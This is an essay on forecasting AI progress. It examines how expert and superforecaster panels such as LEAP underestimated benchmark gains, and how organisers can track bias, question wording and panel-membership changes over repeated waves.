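LEAP's early forecasts have the same fault. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that a model reached the 2030 figure a few weeks after the survey closed. The jump looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader commenting on the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

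The panel's forecasts went out of date even faster for the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes came on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this measurement was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

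Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these and other forecasts with events up to October. LEAP's median expert expected a score of 75 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but the best model reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

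Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to include, and the result favours his own view, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also reports his own misses. On LEAP, he had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". That forecast was far off about the mathematics, but it may still earn an excellent score under LEAP's rules.

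Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also thought too much in percentage points. When a benchmark follows a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a score that looks stuck near zero can be improving quickly. An organiser could help by showing panelists past scores as odds as well as percentages.

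### When the whole panel is wrong in the same direction

In LEAP's panel, 23 per cent of experts had a central forecast of at least 90 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The score of 94 per cent in 2026 was therefore above the middle half of their forecasts for four years later, so a reader who relied on that range instead of the median would still have expected too low a score.

A spread can't show a mistake that all the experts share. Suppose the agreeing panel gives each of ten quarterly events a probability between 15 and 25 per cent, and seven of the events happen. No average of the panel's answers could have been a good forecast, because no member ever went above 25 per cent. Some members of the divided panel would have been right, but an organiser couldn't have known beforehand which ones.

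The Brier score doesn't reveal this kind of fault either, because squaring an error removes its direction. The organiser should also publish the average of the result minus the forecast, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. For the agreeing panel above, with an average answer of 20 per cent, that would be 0.7 − 0.2, or +0.5. An average near zero would mean the panel's misses had roughly cancelled out, while a long run of positive figures would give readers reason to expect more surprises in the same direction. A simple extension of the trend, published next to the panel's forecast, would be another good warning, since the tournament's participants couldn't beat it.

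The panels have underestimated how quickly models improve on tests, but that doesn't show that they underestimate how quickly things change outside tests. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect of AI on employment or economic output by now. The tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. Moving the forecast earlier therefore makes sense for the next benchmark question, but there is no good way to work out how many years to take off a date for AGI.

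### Does accuracy now predict accuracy later?

The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust more. They found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the probability they gave to catastrophes by 2100. The most and least accurate quarters of participants didn't differ systematically in how much risk they expected.

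Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, so the tournament could test only whether people who were accurate in the short term agreed about the long term, and they didn't. Their disagreement doesn't show that good short-term forecasters are bad at long-term forecasting. The more the questions dealt with slow-moving quantities, the less they could distinguish between people who disagree about AI. The next batch of questions closes in 2030 and includes one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

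Murphy and colleagues ran a similar check on members of the public whose accuracy they knew from other studies. The less accurate ones tended to predict faster progress on the Millennium problems, drug discovery and self-driving taxis, while the more accurate ones tended to predict more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship. All the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. On the Millennium problems, the forecasts of people with better records tended to be slightly further from what happened.

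A near-term result can help to choose between long-term views if they predicted different things. Suppose one group expects AGI by 2032 and gave a 30 per cent chance to a FrontierMath score above 90 per cent in 2026, while another expects AGI after 2060 and gave it 3 per cent. If the score is reached, a neutral reader's odds in favour of the first group should rise tenfold. If both groups had given it 30 per cent, the odds wouldn't change, however impressive the score. The lack of a large effect on employment so far is weak evidence for the same reason, because people with very different expectations about AGI mostly expected it.

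*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. A quarterly panel can help reduce that shortage. Once 30 or 40 of its questions have closed, the organiser can split the members by accuracy and publish the headline number for each half. If the halves agree, readers no longer need to wonder whether the better forecasters know something the others don't. If they differ, readers will want to see the more accurate half's reasons, although the difference might still be luck.

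### Repeating the question

A quarterly series is useful only if changes in the number reflect changes in opinion, so the organiser should repeat the question and its background notes word for word. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the framing of a question can move the forecast date for AGI by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so adding a sentence to the introduction could shift the forecast as much as a year of dramatic news.

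Background notes go out of date, though. LEAP told its panelists about a record of 1.5 hours, which had doubled before the survey closed. The organiser can put recent news in a separate, dated briefing and record when each person answered, then compare the answers from before and after a result like METR's.

If a question's wording has a serious fault, the organiser should give the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half for one wave. If the old version gets a median of 20 per cent and the new one 26, readers will know that about six points of any later difference come from the wording. With only ten members, random halves would differ too much by chance, so asking everyone both versions and publishing two series for a while is better.

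Even if its wording stays the same, a question with a fixed deadline changes a little each year because less time remains. Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 4 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in each year that it hasn't already done so. With ten years to go, the overall chance is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 per cent. A year later, if AI still hasn't crossed, it is 31 per cent. A panel that stays at 34 per cent now expects slightly faster progress, even though its chart is flat.

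### Changed minds and changed membership

Suppose that between two waves the divided panel loses its two most sceptical members, who had answered 1 and 2 per cent, and gains two who answer 40 and 70. The other eight repeat their earlier answers.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all ten members | 20% | 45% |
| Mean of all ten members | 33.1% | 43.8% |
| Median of the eight who answered both times | 40% | 40% |
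| Mean of the eight who answered both times | 41% | 41% |

The headline number has more than doubled, and nobody has changed their mind. For a panel that stays the same size, the change in the mean splits exactly into two parts:

change in mean = (total change among returning members + newcomers' total − leavers' total) / number of members

Here it is (0 + 110 − 3) / 10, or 10.7 points, all from changes in membership. The median has no such simple formula, so the organiser should publish it both for the whole panel and for the members who answered both waves.

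In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, about AI's impact by 2040. Answers were on the scale from windshield wipers (level 5) to the rise of humans (level 10). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

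These were the same people, so new members can't explain the rise. Most moved little, with about 74 per cent staying within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15 per cent went up by more than one level and 11 per cent went down by more than one. A headline saying that experts had raised their expectations would be accurate, but it would omit the large moves down, which were almost as common as the large moves up.

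Matching can bias the results, because the people who stay for nine months may differ from those who leave. If sceptics get bored and drop out, the matched group will contain too few of them in both waves. The organiser can check for this by comparing the first-wave answers of people who stayed and people who left.

LEAP's membership seems to have changed quickly at the start. According to the questionnaires, the panel was 40 per cent computer scientists and 10 per cent economists in the first wave, and 30 and 20 per cent in the second. Murphy and colleagues plan to reweight later answers to match the earlier mix if the panel changes much. That works for professions, which the organiser can count, but it wouldn't have helped the divided panel if everyone who left or joined had been a computer scientist.

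### Reading shifts in published dates

The date in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. These dates come from two groups of respondents, the second much larger, so the shift doesn't necessarily show that experts changed their minds.

Surveying researchers from more venues in 2023 made little difference to the opinions collected, so it probably doesn't explain the shift. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably changed some people's forecasts. But we can't tell from the timing whether most researchers moved their forecasts by about a decade or a minority moved theirs by several decades. If a few hundred people had answered both surveys, their answers would have shown which happened.

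Following individuals avoids that problem. In 2023 and 2024, most people who have published several dated forecasts of AGI moved them earlier. During 2025 many moved them later, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Those who published new forecasts between January and April 2026 all moved them earlier again. Comparing only the start and end of the period would miss the reversal in 2025.

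These records are messier than a panel's. Each person has their own definition of AGI, and some changed it between forecasts, so the direction of a change in someone's forecast is more reliable than its size. People also tend to publish when they have something new to say, which makes opinion look less stable than it is. A panel that asks everyone the same question every quarter also gets answers from people who haven't changed their minds.

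### Replacing questions and logging changes

The best model scores 94 per cent on FrontierMath, so a question about next quarter's score is no longer worth asking. The organiser should choose a harder replacement while the old question is still informative, ask both questions in at least one wave, and announce the change before collecting the answers. The old question stays in the record until it closes, so that the panel can't avoid a bad score by dropping it.

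For an index, the organiser can also use the overlapping wave to join the two series. If the index stands at 60 with the old questions and 45 with the new ones in that wave, and the new version then rises to 50, the joined series goes from 60 to 65. The joined series shows the change correctly, but its level no longer has a simple meaning, so the chart needs a mark at the join. Probabilities of crossing a threshold can't be joined this way, so the organiser has to start a new line if the threshold changes.

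Corrections belong in the record as well. The background notes for LEAP's first wave gave the wrong total for blue-collar workers in 2024, apparently copied from the white-collar table. Murphy and colleagues left the wrong total in the published questionnaire, because panelists had seen it, and gave the right one in a footnote. That is good practice, but the same footnote also appears under the white-collar table, where the total was correct.

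The log can be short. This one covers the divided panel's second wave.

> **Wave 2.** The median is 45 per cent, up from 20. None of the eight members who answered both waves changed their answer, and their median is 40 per cent in both. The whole change comes from two members leaving and two joining. We have not changed the question, its background notes or the pooling rule. From the next wave, we will ask about a harder mathematics benchmark alongside FrontierMath. Our first report wrongly gave the closing date as 2036. The members saw the correct date, 31 December 2035.

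On a panel this small, anyone can compare the two published lists of answers and work out that the members who left had given 1 and 2 per cent. The organiser should warn members about this when they join.
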